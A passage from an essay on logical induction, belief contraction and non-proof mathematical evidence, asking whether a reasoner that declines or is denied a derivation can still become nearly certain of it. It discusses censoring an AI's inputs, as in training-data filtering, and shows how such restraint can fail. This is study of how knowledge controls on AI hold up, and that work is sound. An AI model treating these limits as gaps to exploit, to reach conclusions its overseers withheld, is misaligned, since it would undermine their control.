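The theorems also set no limit on how long the inductor may take to learn. The trader in the proof of provability induction shows how long the wait could be. With the slow program from before, it might buy S₂ on day 2, and the proof would arrive on day 10. It could then buy S₁₀, whose proof arrives on day one billion. The proof of its third purchase would arrive on a day whose number has a billion digits. By then the trader would have made about 30 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this trader because it makes the proof easy, and they say a cleverer one would exploit the prices faster.

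No program can calculate, for every theorem, an upper limit on how long a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of it. Suppose a program could calculate a deadline for every sentence and every margin, meaning a day after which the inductor's credence would always be within that margin of 1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then run two searches side by side, one for a proof of the sentence and one for a missed deadline. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the second succeeds, because a logical inductor's credence in a sentence that the theory can't prove settles somewhere below 1. Together the searches would determine whether any given sentence was a theorem, which no program can do for arithmetic. This result applies to every logical inductor, not just the one that Garrabrant and colleagues built.

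Mercier and colleagues object to any credences that have guarantees only in the limit. They criticize a different construction, but a logical inductor's limiting credences are also of the kind they study, which a computer can approach but never calculate. They accept that statisticians often rely on results about infinitely large samples, but statisticians can usually say how fast their estimates improve as the sample grows. Mercier and colleagues find credences that lack this information "wholly unsatisfying".

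The objection is right about the limit but a bit weaker against the daily prices. A program can calculate the daily prices exactly, and they can be accurate long before they reach their limits. But we can't tell from the theorems whether today's prices are already accurate.

The logical induction algorithm is too slow to use in practice. To test one set of candidate prices, it checks every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false. For 100 sentences that means about 10³⁰ labellings, and it may have to test an enormous number of candidates every day. Garrabrant and colleagues say the algorithm is not for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out. Its main idea, combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones, is nevertheless common in machine learning, and they hope logical induction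 will inspire usable methods in the same way.

A logical inductor also can't choose what to think about. Someone who wanted its opinion on Goldbach's conjecture couldn't tell it to concentrate on that. Declining a derivation is a choice of this kind, so the algorithm can't decline one. It receives proofs on a schedule it doesn't control, and the only way to represent a refusal is to keep certain theorems off that schedule.

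### The first two premises

The argument against relying on restraint assumes that a capable reasoner holds credences on statements it has not derived. Standard probability theory made this look like a mistake. Logical induction removes that objection by showing that a program can hold such credences without being omniscient and without giving any efficient bettor an unlimited profit. But an algorithm that nobody can run is not evidence that mathematicians or existing AI systems assign such credences well.

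The second premise, that some of these credences reach near-certainty, is too weak in one respect. Hacking's rule allows a reasoner to give 0.99 to a theorem it hasn't derived, but the logical induction criterion eventually requires credences that high for a sequence of provable statements. A reasoner that kept its credences at 0.90 out of respect for a restraint could lose ten cents a share forever. The criterion also rules out unwarranted confidence about remote digits of π, where a reasoner that kept giving 0.99 to "this digit is a 7" would lose money too.

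Much therefore depends on whether the reasoner has seen questions similar to the excluded one settled, and on whether the answers follow a pattern it can use quickly. For example, a reasoner could decline to work out whether the next program built from a familiar template will eventually finish running and still be almost sure of the answer. A question about an entirely new kind of engine may have no settled questions like it. In that case, these theorems give no reason to expect near-certainty, though they don't rule it out.

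## What if the forbidden theorem is withheld from the reasoner's proofs?

A logical inductor can't refuse a derivation, but someone can edit the list of proved sentences it receives. The 2016 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues doesn't discuss edited lists, so the cases below are applications of its theorems, not results from the paper.

The theorems apply because they require only that the list grow day by day, contain finitely many sentences at any time, and come from a program. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every such list has a logical inductor. If a censor deletes sentences by a rule that a computer can follow, much as a developer might filter an AI's training data, the censored list has a logical inductor too. We can then ask how confident that inductor becomes in a forbidden sentence F that the full theory proves.

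### Deleting one sentence

Let F be "333 is not prime", and suppose the censor deletes only F. The list still contains "333 = 9 × 37" and "if 333 = 9 × 37, then 333 is not prime". A plausible world has to agree with the list and with simple logic, so it must still label F true. The deletion therefore makes no new worlds plausible.

The limit coherence theorem guarantees that a logical inductor's credences settle at values that obey the ordinary rules of probability, with a credence of 1 in whatever the list implies. If the credence in F settled below 1, a trader could profit forever by buying a share of F every day, just as with "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. The trader only has to wait until the listed sentences imply F, and never needs to see F itself on the list. The credence in F therefore goes to 1, as it would without the censor.

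In the standard example, where sentences appear in order of proof length, the deletion doesn't even delay the trader. The only rule there is modus ponens, which derives F from G and "G implies F". Unless F is an axiom, its shortest proof ends with modus ponens and contains shorter proofs of G and "G implies F", so both sentences are on the list before F would have appeared.

Even if the censor also deletes every sentence that implies F by itself, such as "F and F" and "not not F", the remaining theorems can still imply F together. Because F is a theorem, so is "333 is not prime, or Goldbach's conjecture is true", and so is "333 is not prime, or Goldbach's conjecture is false". Neither implies F by itself, but together they do. There is a pair like this for every sentence in the language, and the censor would have to delete at least one member of each pair.

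### Cutting every route

To make F unprovable, the censor has to remove something from every proof of it. A toy theory with five axioms shows what this involves. The forbidden sentence is R, "333 is not prime", and the axioms are:

- P: the digits of 333 add up to 9.
- P → Q: if the digits of 333 add up to 9, then 9 divides 333.
- Q → R: if 9 divides 333, then 333 is not prime.
- S: 2^332 leaves remainder 256 on division by 333.
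- S → R: if 2^332 leaves remainder 256 on division by 333, then 333 is not prime.

R has two proofs. Casting out nines uses P, P → Q and Q → R, and Fermat's test uses S and S → R. The censor must remove at least one axiom from each proof, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 minimal ways to block R. Most of them also prevent the reasoner from proving something besides R.

| Axioms removed | What the reasoner can still prove out of P, Q and S |
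|---|---|
| Q → R and S → R | P, Q and S |
| P → Q and S → R | P and S |
| Q → R and S | P and Q |
| P and S → R | S |
| P → Q and S | P |
| P and S | nothing |

Removing Q → R and S → R looks best because the reasoner keeps all three facts about 333, but in ordinary arithmetic both axioms are instances of general rules. The first follows from the definition of a prime and the second from Fermat's theorem, so a reasoner that kept those rules would immediately recover both axioms. A reasoner that lost S could also recover it by multiplying. A censor would therefore have to damage the definition of a prime or the basic rules for adding and multiplying to make "333 is not prime" unprovable in ordinary arithmetic.

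Philosophers and computer scientists study this kind of removal under the name of belief contraction. The standard account is the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Oveisi, Delgrande and colleagues (2017) explain that contraction in this theory means retracting a sentence along with whatever else has to go so that the remaining beliefs don't imply it. Sven Ove Hansson's version, kernel contraction, follows the same steps as the toy example. One finds each minimal set of beliefs that implies the unwanted sentence and removes at least one member of each.

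The original AGM theory describes a reasoner by a belief set, which contains all its own logical consequences. Later work often uses a belief base, which is usually finite and need not contain them. Oveisi and colleagues consider bases more suitable for finite machines and arguably better models of thinking agents. The difference matters to the censor because a deductive process lists theorems as well as axioms. If the list contains the theorem "P implies R", R still follows from that theorem and P after the censor deletes Q → R and S → R. The censor should edit the axioms and regenerate the theorems from what remains.

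Even then, the censor may not be able to tell whether it has succeeded. It can for the toy theory, by checking all 16 ways of labelling P, Q, R and S true or false, but for arithmetic, no program can determine in every case whether a set of axioms implies a given sentence.

A different procedure avoids this problem. The censor goes through the full list in order and keeps each sentence unless that sentence, together with those already kept, implies F by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each check involves finitely many sentences, so a program can carry it out. The kept sentences never imply F by these rules, because any such implication would need only finitely many of them, and the censor would have rejected the last of those.

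But what survives depends on the order in which the censor works. If it takes the five axioms in the order above, it rejects Q → R and S → R, and the reasoner keeps P, Q and S. If it takes them in reverse, it rejects S and P, and the reasoner can prove none of the three. On a full list of theorems, the censor can also reject results that have nothing to do with 333. Let T be a theorem on some unrelated subject with a much longer proof than F. Since F is a theorem, so is "F or not T", which has a fairly short proof. If the censor keeps "F or not T", it must reject T when T's proof arrives later, because the two together imply F, and so the reasoner never sees T.

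Someone else has to do the censoring, because a reasoner that ran this procedure on itself couldn't stay ignorant of F. Every sentence on the full list is a theorem, so the first rejection amounts to a proof of F.

### How sure the reasoner can still be

If the censor manages to block every proof of F, then F is independent of the remaining theory, which can neither prove nor refute it. Because logical inductors are non-dogmatic, their credence in F converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

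The credence can't go to 1, because a trader could then exploit the prices. As the price of F rose towards $1, the trader could sell one share at 50 cents or more, a second at 75 cents or more, a third at 87.5 cents or more, and so on, halving the possible loss each time. If F is true, the trader pays out $1 a share, but its total loss is never more than 50 + 25 + 12.5 + ... cents, or $1. If F is false, it keeps everything it received, which is over $9 after ten sales and grows without limit. No sentence on the list ever rules out the worlds in which F is false, so this unlimited possible gain for a limited possible loss counts as exploitation, which can't happen to a logical inductor's prices.

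F is true, so the trader would only ever lose money. But the logical induction criterion counts winnings in any world that the list hasn't excluded, and the censor keeps the list from ever excluding worlds where F is false. The reasoner keeps some doubt about F only because of this.

The doubt can be very small. A further theorem, the Occam bounds, limits the final credence in an unprovable sentence to at most

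1 − C × 2^(−κ).

Here κ is the complexity of the sentence, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and C is a positive constant, the same for all sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues give no value for C. If it were 1, the credence in a sentence with a complexity of 10 bits could still reach 0.999. With a complexity of 100 bits, it could come within 10^(−30) of certainty, and a smaller C would allow it to come even closer. If the theory can't refute the sentence either, there is a matching lower limit of C × 2^(−κ), so the credence could also be close to 0. Removing every proof of F therefore prevents certainty about F, but these bounds still allow near-certainty.

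The consistency of arithmetic is a natural example of a theorem whose every proof can be withheld. The standard axioms of set theory prove that the Peano axioms never lead to a contradiction, but Gödel showed that the Peano axioms can't prove this themselves. If a censor deleted from a set theorist's list everything that can't be proved from the Peano axioms, the reasoner would never see a proof that arithmetic is consistent. Its credence in that statement would stay below 1 forever, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it need not even be high.

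The same reasoner would still become nearly certain of every practical consequence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any function f a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, the credence on day n in "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1. If f(n) is 10 to the power 10ⁿ, the limit on day 2 is already a 1 followed by 100 zeros. Each of these limited claims is a theorem of the Peano axioms, because one could in principle check all the proofs up to that length. The censor withholds only the general statement, and its absence would make little difference to someone who just wants to use arithmetic without meeting a contradiction.

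Withholding F also doesn't stop the reasoner from working out what would follow if F were true. The conditional credence in A given B is the credence in "A and B" divided by the credence in B. A logical inductor's early credences can make this ratio greater than 1. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a reasoner that hasn't yet learned how "and" works and assigns 0.12 to "A and B" but 0.01 to B, for a ratio of 12. They therefore cap the ratio at 1. They prove that, with this cap, the credences conditional on B form a logical inductor for the theory with B added, a result they call closure under conditioning.

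So if someone asks the censored reasoner to suppose F, its answers have the same guarantees as those of a reasoner with F on its list. It can also suppose the deleted axioms. Even if all of arithmetic were deleted, conditioning on the Peano axioms would recover a logical inductor for them. A censor who fears what the reasoner might do with F therefore has to worry about anyone, including the reasoner itself, who knows enough to ask it to suppose F.

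### Hearing how similar questions came out

Now suppose the censor withholds a family of sentences. Let F₁ be "33 is not prime", F₂ "333 is not prime", F₃ "3333 is not prime", and so on. All are true, because 3 divides each number. The censor blocks every derivation of each sentence, but the reasoner learns the results of earlier cases, perhaps because someone else tests the numbers and announces what they find.

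Suppose a program can list a family of sentences F₁, F₂, ... and the whole family is consistent with the theory. By a theorem called uniform non-dogmatism, there is then some number ε above zero such that a logical inductor's limiting credence in "F₁ and F₂ and ... and Fₙ" is at least ε for every n. A logical inductor therefore can't treat each sentence like a separate coin toss, which would make its credence that the first n are all true 1/2ⁿ, or less than one in a million by the twentieth. Garrabrant and colleagues use the theorem to show that a logical inductor can give positive credence to all the axioms of a theory being true together, even when there are infinitely many, as in set theory.

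The proof again relies on cheap bets. If the price of these combined sentences fell to a tenth of a cent, a trader could buy a thousand shares for $1 and stand to gain $999. If the price kept falling towards zero, other traders could gain more and more for the same $1. One can scale these traders down and combine them into a single trader that risks at most $1 in total but has no limit on its possible winnings. No sentence on the list ever rules out the world in which all the bets pay, so this trader would exploit the prices.

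The credence that the first n sentences are all true is the credence in F₁, times the credence in F₂ given F₁, times the credence in F₃ given F₁ and F₂, and so on. If infinitely many of these factors were at or below some fixed number less than 1, such as 0.95, the product would go to zero. Since the product stays at or above ε, the credence in the next sentence, given all the earlier ones, must tend to 1.

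If ε were 0.01, at most 89 of the factors could be 0.95 or less, because 0.95^89 is just above 0.01 and 0.95^90 is just below it. At most 458 could be 0.99 or less. The theorem doesn't give a value for ε, but even if ε were 10^(−30), at most 1,346 of the factors could be 0.95 or less. But the low factors could come anywhere in the sequence, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a high credence about 333 in particular.

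The reasoner's credence that the next thousand cases, or the next million, will all come out the same way also tends to 1. But its credence in the generalisation "no number of this form is prime" need not tend to 1, because logical inductors don't satisfy Gaifman's condition.

These are the credences the reasoner would reach with unlimited time to think about its evidence. With limited time, it needs a pattern that it can use quickly. If an efficient program can write down the family, and by day n the reasoner has heard about every case before the nth, then its credence in Fₙ on day n also tends to 1. This follows from closure under conditioning and provability induction. The remote digits of π are different, because no known program can list their true values quickly enough.

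If the reasoner hears nothing about the earlier cases, uniform non-dogmatism guarantees almost nothing about Fₙ. For example, a reasoner could have credence of about 0.5 that all these numbers are prime and about 0.5 that none are. Its credence in each Fₙ would then be about 0.5, however large n is, and so would its credence in the whole family, which satisfies the theorem. But if it were told that 33 is not prime, it would become almost certain that none of the others are either.

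Garrabrant and colleagues describe a logical inductor as doing empirical, or scientific, induction when it learns about statements its theory leaves open. Once the censor cuts every proof, the reasoner can no longer answer the question by thought alone and has to treat it like an unseen coin toss. It can still learn about unseen tosses from the results of others it hears about, so the censor has to control those results as well as the proofs to keep the reasoner unsure.

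### What a refusal leaves in place

A reasoner that declines a derivation keeps all its premises, so it is more like the reasoner whose list lacks only F than one that has lost some axioms. If it is a logical inductor, its credence in F still goes to 1.

The comparison is imperfect because the model does some of the declined reasoning automatically. Plausible worlds have to respect simple logic, so a logical inductor can't go on accepting both G and "G implies F" while doubting F. Hacking's mathematician can accept both and still doubt F because she has never combined them. Limit coherence doesn't prove that she will become sure of F, though anyone who had combined them could keep winning bets against her.

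Keeping a reasoner unsure of F by withholding information means deleting premises, which also removes support for any other conclusions that need them. Theorems of elementary arithmetic are about the worst candidates, since their proofs use rules that the rest of arithmetic also uses. Withholding a conclusion does much less damage if it depends on a premise that nothing else needs. Suppose the only way to work out that an untried engine would run depends on one measurement of an unusual alloy. A censor could delete that measurement and leave the rest of physics alone. The reasoner might still think the engine would probably run, and would become more confident if it heard that a long series of similar engines had all worked.

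## How sure can one be of a mathematical statement without a proof?

Mathematicians who check cases of a conjecture gather the same kind of evidence that the long series of working engines provided. They also estimate how many exceptions a conjecture should have, and run tests that pick numbers at random. Some of this evidence justifies near-certainty, but some has badly misled people.

### Checking cases

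Mathematicians have checked Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, in more cases than almost any other open problem. Tomás Oliveira e Silva, Siegfried Herzog and Silvio Pardi reported in 2014 that they had tested every even number up to 4 × 10^18 by computer, about two billion billion cases, and found no exception.

If the even numbers checked so far were a random sample of all even numbers, few people would still doubt the conjecture. But nobody can draw a random sample from an infinite list, and the checked numbers are all at the small end. Three other conjectures passed long runs of checks and turned out to be false.

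In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). C. B. Haselgrove disproved this in 1958, and Minoru Tanaka later found that the smallest exception is n = 906,150,257. Someone who had checked the first 900 million values of n would have found no exception.

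The Mertens conjecture is about a score given to each positive whole number. A number with a repeated prime factor scores 0. Any other number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The conjecture was that, for every n above 1, the total score of the numbers up to n lies between −√n and √n. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 by showing that the total exceeds 1.06 × √n for some n. No one has found a specific n that violates the conjecture, including Greg Hurst, who searched up to 10^16.

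The third case is li(x), a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to x. At one billion it gives 50,849,235, which is 1,701 too many. It gives too many at every x checked so far, up to 10^19. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it gives too few for infinitely many x. The smallest x where anyone expects this is near 1.4 × 10^316.

### Estimating how many exceptions there should be

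Unlike these three, Goldbach's conjecture has an argument that exceptions should be rarer among large numbers than among small ones. The argument is heuristic, meaning that it estimates a mathematical answer under assumptions that are open to revision. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) describe the main assumption in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If we have probabilities for A and for B but know nothing about how the two are related, we multiply them to get the probability of both, and revise the answer if we later notice a connection.

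They apply this to pairs of primes that differ by 2, but it works for Goldbach too. By the logarithm rule from earlier, a number near n = 4 × 10^18 has about 1 chance in 42.8 of being prime, so the chance that two numbers of this size are both prime is about 1 in 42.8², or 1 in 1,835. There are n/2 ways to split n into two whole numbers. The expected number of splits into two primes is therefore

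(2 × 10^18) ÷ 1,835 ≈ 1.1 × 10^15.

If we also treat the splits as independent of each other, the chance that none of them works is about e^(−1.1 × 10^15), or a decimal point followed by roughly 470 trillion zeros. Larger even numbers have more splits and are even less likely to fail. The chances for all of them add up to only about 2,000 times the first term, so the total still has roughly 470 trillion zeros after the decimal point.

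The estimate is crude. For n = 1,000,000 it predicts about 2,600 splits into two primes, but there are 5,402. Some of the error comes from ignoring divisibility. For example, if two numbers add up to an even number and one is odd, the other must be odd too, which makes it more likely to be prime. Correcting for this and for divisibility by other primes raises the prediction to about 4,600. But even if the estimate for 4 × 10^18 were a million times too high, exceptions would still be extremely unlikely.

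Checking cases is informative for Goldbach's conjecture because small even numbers are the most likely to be counterexamples. They have the fewest ways to be written as a sum of two primes (4 has only 2 + 2), and the conjecture holds for all of them.

A similar argument gives the opposite answer for the Mertens conjecture. If the scores behaved like coin tosses, their total would usually be of the order of √n, but it would pass any fixed multiple of √n infinitely often, at longer and longer intervals. I. J. Good, the statistician who proposed "dynamic probability", made this comparison with Robert Churchhouse in 1968, seventeen years before the disproof. Anyone who trusted this heuristic argument would have doubted the conjecture, even though the checked cases supported it.

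Heuristic arguments can also fail. Christiano and colleagues point out that the same method predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The calculated probability accounts for chance but not for the possibility of an overlooked connection, so it would be a mistake to treat the 470 trillion zeros as a credence. If a reasoner thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that some unknown regularity spoils the Goldbach estimate, and that the conjecture would be false in half of those cases, its credence in the conjecture should be 0.9995, however large the checked range gets.

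Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously because, without a precise definition of a good heuristic argument, people can produce spurious ones for conclusions they already like.

Good heuristic arguments don't always lead to near-certainty either. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into a string of 256 bits. If its outputs behave like random strings, the chance that at least one of the 2^256 possible 256-bit inputs gives all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63, and more reasoning of the same kind won't change this estimate.

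### Making heuristic arguments precise

Christiano, Neyman and Xu worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that hopes to use such arguments to predict how neural networks behave. They propose a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a mathematical statement and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which leaves the question open unless it accepts a proof, an estimator always gives a number. A logical inductor does too, but it assigns a high probability to a statement because similar statements have turned out true. An estimator is supposed to do so for a reason specific to the statement, so it could in principle help with a one-off question.

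They list six properties that an estimator should have, including accepting what proofs establish, ignoring irrelevant arguments, and treating two quantities as independent until an argument connects them. They knew of no estimator with all six. One simple estimator that fails takes the highest and lowest values that the arguments prove possible and guesses the midpoint. Let A and B be two statements about which nobody can prove anything. The estimator gives 1/2 to each of "A and B", "A but not B", "B but not A" and "neither". Exactly one of these is true, so the guesses should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

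*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on, up to √120. With no digits known, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The first digit is 5, so the guess rises to 90.5, and after all twenty digits it reaches the true sum, 78. Before looking at the first digit, the estimator should expect its next guess to be 90 on average, because if it expected 91, it should already have guessed 91.

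Estimates whose errors are unrelated to even a short list of simple predictors can be hard to compute. For one problem involving products of random quantities, researchers proved that even the simplest such estimate, a weighted sum of the predictors, is at least as hard to compute as counting all the solutions of a logical puzzle, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

In 2025 Neyman published a conjecture about whether reasons of this kind always exist. It concerns circuits that reversibly scramble 3n bits, and whether any input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and in a random circuit each has a 1 in 2^n chance of giving such an output, so for n = 10 one expects about 1,024 hits. The probability of no hits is then about e^(−1024), so a circuit that has none probably has a special structure that explains why. Neyman conjectures that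 a fast program could recognise a short explanation for every circuit with no hits, while accepting no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. If that is wrong, some patterns have no explanation that a reasoner could check, and heuristic arguments will sometimes fail without warning.

### Tests with a proven error rate

Randomised tests avoid this weakness because a theorem limits how often they go wrong. The best known is the Miller–Rabin test for primes. To test 333, one writes 333 − 1 as 4 × 83, picks a random number a between 1 and 332, and finds the remainders when a^83 and a^166 are divided by 333. If 333 were prime, either the first remainder would be 1 or one of the two would be 332. For a = 2 the remainders are 50 and 169, so 333 is not prime.

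Some choices of a let a number that isn't prime pass. For 333 there are only two, 1 and 332. Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that for any odd number that isn't prime, at most a quarter of the choices let it pass. The chance that such a number passes k rounds with independent random choices is therefore at most 4^(−k), which is about 8 × 10^(−25) for 40 rounds.

That figure is the chance that a non-prime passes. The chance that a number which has passed is non-prime also depends on how the number was chosen. A randomly chosen number near 10^100 has about 1 chance in 230 of being prime, so the odds before testing are 229 to 1 against. If it passes 40 rounds, the chance that it isn't prime is at most about 229 × 8 × 10^(−25), or 2 × 10^(−22). A computer fault during the test is a much more likely source of error.

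In this case, more rounds of the same test can give certainty. Gary Miller's original 1976 version made no random choices but relied on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. Eric Bach later showed that, if the hypothesis is true, it is enough to try every a up to twice the square of the number's natural logarithm. For a number near 10^100, that means about 106,000 values. Now that the hypothesis has been proved, passing all 106,000 rounds proves that the number is prime, while passing 40 random rounds leaves a doubt of 2 × 10^(−22).

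### Opinions that the proofs of 2026 put to the test

AI systems settled many well-known conjectures in the autumn of 2026, so one can compare what experts had believed with what turned out to be true.

The Riemann hypothesis is that a certain function connected with the primes takes the value zero only on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Before there was a proof, people had checked more than 12 trillion of these zeros and found them all on the line, according to the news analysis *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026). Most mathematicians believed the hypothesis, but Littlewood, who knew from his own theorem how little checked cases can mean, wrote in 1962 that he thought it false, and Aleksandar Ivić published a list of reasons for doubt in 2003. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof found with the company's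 model Claude and written for Lean, a program that checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof a day later.

Experts had been much less sure about the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast method can even slightly improve on the standard approximations unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). Barak, in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, and Aaronson, in *Subhash Khot’s prizewinning research*, wrote that there was no consensus on whether it was true. OpenAI's AI system proved it in October 2026. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had never doubted the conjecture, though many of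 Moshkovitz's colleagues had.

Three other widely held beliefs turned out to be false. Each was that some problem has no algorithm much faster than the known ones. Bill Gasarch had written down the reasons for believing them two years earlier, and he published the note in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) after the refutations. His main reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed.

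| Statement | Opinion beforehand | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Most believed it, with some prominent doubters | True |
| Unique Games Conjecture | No consensus | True |
| Randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory (L = BPL) | Hardly anyone doubted it | True |
| A suitable lookup table makes any quantum operation quick (unitary synthesis) | Most experts expected the opposite | True |
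| Finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to 0 takes about n² steps (3SUM) | Widely believed | False |
| Finding all shortest routes between n places takes about n³ steps (APSP) | Widely believed | False |
| Solving the logical puzzles called 3-SAT takes exponential time (ETH) | Widely believed | False |

Aaronson's post describes the results on L = BPL and unitary synthesis, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the one on ETH.

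One can't calculate an error rate from this table. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, and the solved ones may not be typical. The cases also aren't independent. The last three beliefs rested on much the same reasoning, so their failures are closer to one large mistake than to three separate ones.

Still, the pattern makes sense, because people who fail to find an algorithm have tried only the ideas that occur to people, which are a small and biased sample of all algorithms. This is a bit like checking a conjecture only for small numbers. No heuristic argument comparable to the one for Goldbach's conjecture suggests that undiscovered algorithms should be rare.

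The beliefs were also more precise than the evidence for them. The new 3SUM algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps, which, ignoring constant factors, saves less than 2% on a list of a billion numbers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new 3-SAT algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store such a puzzle. No experiment could have shown people who were 99% sure of the official conjecture that they were wrong. They would have been right if they had instead been 99% sure that nobody would solve ordinary 3-SAT puzzles much faster by such a method.

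The best record of opinion in this field is Gasarch's series of polls, which asked complexity theorists and others whether P = NP. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* reports that 61% said no in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among respondents known to have thought seriously about the problem, 99% said no in 2019. These percentages don't measure how confident each respondent was, and 88% could say no even if each were only 60% sure. The polls didn't ask about the Unique Games Conjecture or ETH. In a comment on the 2019 poll, Paul Beame suggested asking about ETH next time, and thought it plausible that P ≠ NP but that a stronger version of ETH was false.

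The P versus NP question was still open in November 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Aaronson once rated P ≠ NP about as certain as not being eaten tomorrow by a giant dancing marmoset from Venus. The evidence for it is better than a failed search. In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, Aaronson describes two huge families of problems, one known to be easy and one apparently hard. Researchers have found countless links within each family but none between them, and a single link from the hard family to the easy one would prove P = NP. Near-certainty may well be justified here, but the evidence still depends on what people have managed to find, and the failure of ETH should make anyone a little less sure that P ≠ NP.

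### Does such confidence count as knowledge?

Mathematicians usually say that nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, even when they would bet heavily that it is. Philosophers disagree about whether mathematicians should talk this way.

Alan Baker, in *Is There a Problem of Induction for Mathematics?* (2007), argues that checking cases shouldn't by itself make anyone more confident in a claim about all numbers, because every number anyone will ever check is small, and size can matter. He says mathematicians trust Goldbach's conjecture because the number of ways to write an even number n as a sum of two primes grows with n. The failures of the Pólya and Mertens conjectures support his argument. But his claim about checking cases may be too strong. Two billion billion successful checks at least rule out a failure rate of one in a million across the even numbers checked, and they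 would do so even if nobody had thought of counting the sums.

By contrast, Alexander Paseau argues in *Knowledge of Mathematics without Proof* (2015) that evidence short of proof can give knowledge, and that some of what mathematicians regard as proved knowledge already rests on such evidence. A common objection to views like this is that high probability doesn't seem to be enough for knowledge. Someone who holds one of ten million lottery tickets can be almost certain of losing, but most people wouldn't say she knows before the draw that she will lose. Defenders of Paseau's view can answer that some ticket has to win and nothing identifies hers as a loser, whereas there is a specific reason to expect Goldbach's conjecture to hold. This answer works less well for 40 rounds of the Miller–Rabin primality test, which do resemble a lottery. However, people readily claim to know things from medical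 tests that are wrong far more often.

In *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997), Don Fallis asks why mathematicians reject randomised tests for establishing theorems. A demand for certainty can't be the reason, because they accept long proofs that may well contain mistakes. There were new examples in 2026. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 new mathematical manuscripts and patched 14 more the day after releasing them. Proof checkers can have faults too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike that year in bugs found in Lean's core and other checkers, after AI models became good at finding them. Programmers responded by writing new checkers and proving that the checkers were correct.

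Kenny Easwaran offers a reason for the mathematicians' attitude in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009). A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced just by going through its steps. A report that a number passed 40 rounds is not transferable, because the reader has to trust that the author picked the test numbers at random and didn't keep trying until 40 bad choices turned up. Jeffrey Jackson replied the same year that randomised arguments can be transferable. A sceptical reader can run 40 rounds of her own, but Easwaran could say that she would then be gathering new evidence, and that the written argument still hadn't convinced her.

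The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an odd case for this standard because, at about 17 million lines, it is too long for any expert to become convinced by reading it through. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working draft of an explanation, and it still leaves thirteen numbered hypotheses without an outright proof. Yet anyone with enough computing power can rerun the check without having to trust Alpöge's choices or honesty. The proof transfers easily from one computer to another, but people believe the theorem because of the computers' output. Most of them are nearly certain of it without having derived it themselves.

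The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gave even people who already believed it a new method. Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) extended that method to a wider class of functions nine days after the announcement. Confidence in the original hypothesis, however strong, would not have made that possible. *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on the number theory blog Persiflage (2026), puts understanding ahead of being first to prove something.

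This dispute does not change what declining a derivation can prevent. Confident belief requires a high credence, such as 0.99, and everyone in the dispute except perhaps Baker would allow that evidence without proof can support one. A reasoner that declines a derivation may lack the derivation's method and knowledge of the conclusion in the strict sense, but it can still bet, plan and act on the conclusion.

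### What remains available after declining the proof

How much of this evidence a reasoner can still collect depends on which calculations it has declined to do. If it has declined only to prove Goldbach's conjecture, it can still check any number of even numbers, because a derivation such as 100 = 47 + 53 reaches a conclusion only about 100. It can also work through the steps of the heuristic estimate, since they lead to an expected number of exceptions and not to a proof. It could do neither if it had declined every explicit method of forming an opinion about the conjecture.

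Randomised primality tests are riskier for a reasoner that is trying to keep a promise not to derive the answer, because if a number isn't prime, the first round will usually prove it. If the number is prime, each round adds confidence without proving anything, and 40 rounds leave the reasoner nearly certain. A reasoner that declined to work out whether 333 is prime, but ran one round to get a rough idea, would almost certainly prove by accident that it isn't.

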